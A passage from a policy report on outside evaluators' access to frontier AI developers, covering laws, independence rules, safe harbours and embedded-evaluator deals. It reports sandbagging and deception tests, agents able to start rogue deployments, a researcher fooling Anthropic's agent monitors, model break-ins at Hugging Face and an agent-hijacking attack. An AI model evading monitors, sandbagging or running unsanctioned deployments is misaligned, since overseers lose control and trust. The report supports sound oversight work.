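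A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a clearer duty to grant access. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* adds that it would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Developers would have to hand over core model materials, and those that refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day. As in the EU, the right of access would belong to a government.

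| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Duty to disclose testing | Duty to grant access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 92 | In force | On request | To the Commission and its experts |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | To the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | To evaluators the developer chooses, with exemptions |
| SB 53 | In force | Yes | None |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | None for developers | None |
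| RAISE Act | Signed | Yes | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Before House committees | Yes | Independent audits for large developers |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed | To the government | To the government |

### Who counts as independent

Leading developers share a small pool of evaluators, so strict independence rules could exclude many of the people best able to do the work. The EU and California have each tried to avoid this.

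Under SB 813, a recognised auditor can accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates and never on terms that depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. The Code of Practice requires external evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The code might allow a normal fee, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would have difficulty qualifying.

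When the Commission appoints experts under Article 92, it has to consider their contracts with the company under evaluation and with any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator such as Irregular, which has worked for several leading developers, would therefore have a lot to declare. These contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone, so the Commission can still appoint experienced evaluators, but it will have to explain its choices convincingly if a developer objects.

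### Voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. The standard requires enough technical access to assess the features being tested. Where relevant, evaluators should also receive the system prompt, information about the training process and data, earlier internal results and known weaknesses. The forum recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can.

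This last rule is simple to apply and hard to dispute, since customers could otherwise change the model in ways that nobody had tested. But it would not help an evaluator who suspects sandbagging in a model that customers can't fine-tune. Developers and evaluators can also disagree about what access a test needs, which weakens both the general requirement of "sufficient" access and the code's requirement of "appropriate" access.

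The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, also published a report on third-party assessment in 2025. Industry guidance can help define what developers accept as best practice, which gives it some weight under the Code of Practice. Member companies would then be helping to set the standard for their own evaluators' access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a company's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

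Brundage and colleagues' levels measure how much confidence an audit of the whole company can justify, while AL1 to AL3, from Charnock and colleagues, describe what an evaluator can do with a model. An evaluator could have full access to a model's activations and still not know whether the developer protects the model's weights or uses a more dangerous model internally. Brundage founded the auditing institute AVERI, which would benefit from wider demand for such audits.

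### Researchers without an agreement

Many people who find faults in AI models have no testing agreement with the developer. If they break the terms of use, they could lose their accounts and be sued for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and about copyright rules against bypassing technical protections. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the anti-hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people don't break it just by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. The decision reduced the danger for researchers, but it did not involve jailbreaks, and even a weak legal threat can discourage someone who can't afford a lawyer.

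Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, they would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Researchers need both, because a company could otherwise close their accounts halfway through a test, or they might not publish their results for fear of being sued.

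One objection to a safe harbour is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Besides the vetting by trusted organisations described earlier, Longpre and colleagues suggested a fair way to appeal suspensions. A safe harbour would protect only research that follows the agreed rules, so it wouldn't excuse real harm.

The Code of Practice has since adopted much of this idea. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators who receive access after release, either for testing a model or for publishing what they find. The evaluators have to meet five conditions. They must not:

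- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately access or use private user data in breach of EU law;
- deliberately use their access for anything that seriously threatens public safety;
- use their findings to threaten the company or others;
- ignore the company's published procedure for reporting flaws.

That procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Without this limit, a company could use its disclosure rules to suppress an embarrassing result. The exception is justified because a jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about weapons may take longer to fix.

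The main gap is that the promise covers only evaluators chosen by the developer. Longpre and colleagues most wanted to help independent researchers who find serious flaws through personal accounts, but the code may not protect them. Developers' own schemes only partly fill the gap, since Anthropic's exemptions depend on a contact inside the company and OpenAI has no special appeals process for researchers.

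## What access do evaluators get in practice, and can remote access suffice?

The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days as a suitable length for most outside tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four for OpenAI's Astra before its release in 2026. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. From 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Until then, the access American evaluators get depends mostly on what they can negotiate.

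### Tests before release

Other evaluators have had short deadlines like SecureBio's. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Leading developers use several evaluators. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and pointed to its report on o3 for some of their findings. This list doesn't show how deeply each one could test the model.

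Evaluators also have to take some facts on trust. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's written assurances about the model. Such assurances can cover things that no prompt would reveal, like whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. They are better than nothing, because a company that lied in writing would risk its reputation, but an evaluator who has only an API can't check them.

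### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. These reviews depend more on access to documents and staff than on queries to a model. For the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) received an unredacted copy of the report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and written answers to questions, and interviewed key employees. For its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

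In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR reached this judgement months before its team got employee-like access.

Evidence withheld from the public mattered most in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

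Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. That is a good sign, but it is weak evidence of how often companies use a veto, because the public may never hear about blocked reviews.

The terms were better in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing text. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

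METR published this review alongside a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR used interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and quotes METR saying that some of the findings behind its conclusions on risk were missing. Readers therefore know that part of the argument is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

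### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. METR assessed the companies over February and March 2026, whereas a normal pre-release test covers one model just before its public release. METR could repeat this assessment regularly.

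According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running through a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

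METR's evidence came partly from benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, which evaluators can run through an API. The companies also supplied information that an API doesn't return, such as details of the models' architecture. These details showed that the most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which made monitoring their written reasoning more likely to work. But METR again had to rely partly on the companies' statements, this time when they said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

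One evaluation needed someone inside the company because it tested the defences around the model, which an ordinary model API doesn't expose. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR didn't conclude that a current model could do the same, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately.

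### The pledges of September 2026

Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model miss two kinds of risk. Staff may use a model inside the company long before its release, and it could cause harm there. The company may also have poor safety procedures, which prompting the model won't reveal. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work within the company as embedded evaluators.

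Embedding evaluators could also help with secrecy. Apollo Research suggests that an independent group could review sensitive details of a training run and publish only its conclusion, though Apollo would itself gain work from such reviews. The group could use what it learned about scheming across several developers, but only if these reviews became normal practice.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to lead the first partnership. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how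 they should report it.

On the same day more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least the following:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company, with no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose their disagreements.
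- Evaluators should be free to publish their methods and findings and to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should follow narrow rules and a time limit.
- Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering results, and funding should continue if those results are unwelcome.
- Evaluators should get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

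Accenture appears not to meet the first condition. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. CNBC noted that the pledges left open who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to.

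### What the companies then agreed to

Publication was the hardest issue to settle. Unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies had publicly supported evaluators' editorial independence in September.

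The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposed remedy was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at a competitor at the same time, which would reduce the risk of leaks but also shrink an already small pool of experts.

OpenAI had already tried a strict arrangement. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, by Soni and Mehraj, describes the terms. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compare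 these agreements with Altman's promise. The table compares these arrangements with METR's position at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Access | Main limits | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Researchers accompanied on site, with devices that stayed there | About three weeks | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose this |
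| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's own risk teams have, for six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No end date announced | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for six people | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold material for security or trade secrecy | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
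| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Only this run in the first phase | Not announced | Not announced in detail |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Only material and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned | No public results about internal-only models |
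| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Few details announced | Not announced | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what the open letter asked for, and the main gap is information about model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators can also work for other companies. But it says it will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter, after internal approval. This exception is important because METR used such details in May to judge whether monitoring a model's reasoning would work. METR also keeps its embedded team's work from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

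Most outside evaluators at Anthropic get less access than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, which has employee-level access, is in the third tier.

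OpenAI gives its assessors deep technical access within a narrow scope. Depending on the task, they can use source code, checkpoints and training data, according to ITPro. But none of the four assessors examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, although poor company procedures were one of Apollo's main reasons for wanting embedded evaluators. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. These agreements fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised, though OpenAI signed them voluntarily and calls them a first phase.

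The main advantage of working inside a company is being able to talk to its employees, but under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out true statements that Apollo can't document. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

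### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators need employees who will speak openly. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", a spokesperson told CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages.

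OpenAI disputed this account, saying it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working closely with independent safety groups remained a core part of its safety work. It announced the four agreements the following month.

According to thezvi, all three were closely involved in METR's report on the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. They later criticised the November agreements, arguing that the terms made it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. Balesni also described seeing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised much more.

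Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. The public evidence doesn't show what the three shared, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. Either way, the remaining staff now have reason to be cautious. The open letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it doesn't mention employees who talk to them. The private staff interviews that METR proposed in October would work better if companies also stated in writing what employees may tell an approved evaluator.

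### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, an evaluator's income wouldn't depend on any one developer's opinion of its findings, but somebody would still have to decide who gets the money.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access to models and free computing credits. METR has disclosed that this encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies". NPR adds that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with people at the companies. An evaluator that takes no fees could still lose access to a company's next model if it displeases the company.

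These ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Disclosure and a choice of evaluators seem more realistic than a ban on all connections.

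### The case for staying outside

Remote access can reach far more evaluators than embedding can, because each embedded person needs a desk, equipment, security checks and staff time, while one interface can serve many groups at once. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expected METR's team to use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents.

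Insider risk is also lower, because an evaluator sees only the outputs it is allowed to request. Companies would therefore have less reason to stop evaluators from working with competitors, and evaluators could keep comparing models from several developers.

An interface can also record how an evaluation was run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", so that if an evaluator discovers months later that a test environment was faulty, the client can find out whether its own tests used it. An API can save the model version, settings and permissions automatically, while informal conversations in person leave no comparable record.

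Working remotely might also make it easier for evaluators to criticise the company, because those who share an office with its staff may come to see problems as the staff do. This is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that it happens to AI evaluators. METR was willing to criticise Anthropic's reports while working closely with the company.

Government testing of ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows that evaluators can develop a working attack without joining the company. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US institute CAISI used early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless. It combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that succeeded about half the time and could take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI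 credits such work with improving security.

The main weakness of remote access is that the company chooses what evaluators can see through the interface. Evaluators can't request documents they haven't been told about. Still, even the open letter's signatories, who want evaluators inside every leading company, describe embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

### When access produces useful evidence

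Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in illustrates the difficulty. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a Redwood researcher initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

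More people would help, but they could not read every transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, in which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At five minutes per transcript, a team of six people each working 1,800 hours a year would need about 71 years to read the flagged ones. Random samples would help little with rare events. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched first contained real break-ins, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. Both internal and outside evaluators therefore need good search tools and time to check what those tools miss.

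Outside scrutiny can lead a developer to find evidence before the evaluator reads anything. Anthropic found the fourth break-in, which its first search had missed, because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR. For this, METR only had to expect a complete set of records and did not need to work on site at Anthropic.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, looked for public signs that anyone acts on evaluators' findings. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk, and it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of 211 safety-related findings, but only one case led to binding action.

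A fix counted in these figures only if the company described it publicly and credited the evaluation, so the 86% of serious findings without a counted fix may include some that were repaired quietly. Companies have some reason to keep repairs quiet, because a detailed notice can help attackers, but outsiders then can't tell whether the problem is gone. After the summer pilot, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

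The study also doesn't compare remote evaluators with those working inside the company, so it can't show which kind of access leads developers to respond more. Casper and colleagues recommend formal rules for responding to findings and checking repairs, as in the food, drug and aviation industries. A developer could do part of this through an API by letting the evaluator rerun the same test on the repaired version.

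### Which questions need people inside

An interface works best for questions about the model when the evaluator knows what to ask for, and less well for questions about the company.

| Question | Is remote access enough? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help someone build a weapon? | Yes | A helpful-only version, fine-tuning and enough time |
| Do the safeguards stop attackers? | Yes | The deployed filters and permission to attack them |
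| Does the model deceive or sandbag? | Largely | Raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and, for some tests, activations |
| Did training reward deception? | Partly | Checkpoints and training records, plus a way to know that they are complete |
| Could agents evade the company's monitoring? | Partly | A copy of the monitoring system, plus tests of the live one |
| Was an incident an isolated failure? | Partly | Searchable logs, plus interviews with the people involved |
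| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | No | Freedom to look through internal records and talk to staff in private |

The first three questions cover most of what evaluators have tested so far. For these, more time and an interface that gives deeper access would help most, and placing evaluators in the developer's office would add little. SecureBio, for example, could have used the other 16 business days to work remotely on OpenAI's system.

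The next three depend on completeness. A developer could let evaluators search training records and internal logs remotely, but the evaluators would still need to know whether anything was missing. One or two evaluators embedded at the developer could trace where the records come from, look for systems that keep no logs, and confirm that the monitoring software being tested is the version in use. Larger teams outside could then do most of the analysis.

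Only the last question needs evaluators inside the company throughout. If a company requires two managers to approve every risky training run, an evaluator can read that rule remotely. But to find out whether the managers review the evidence or just sign the form, the evaluator has to see how they work and hear from staff who don't fear losing their jobs for answering.
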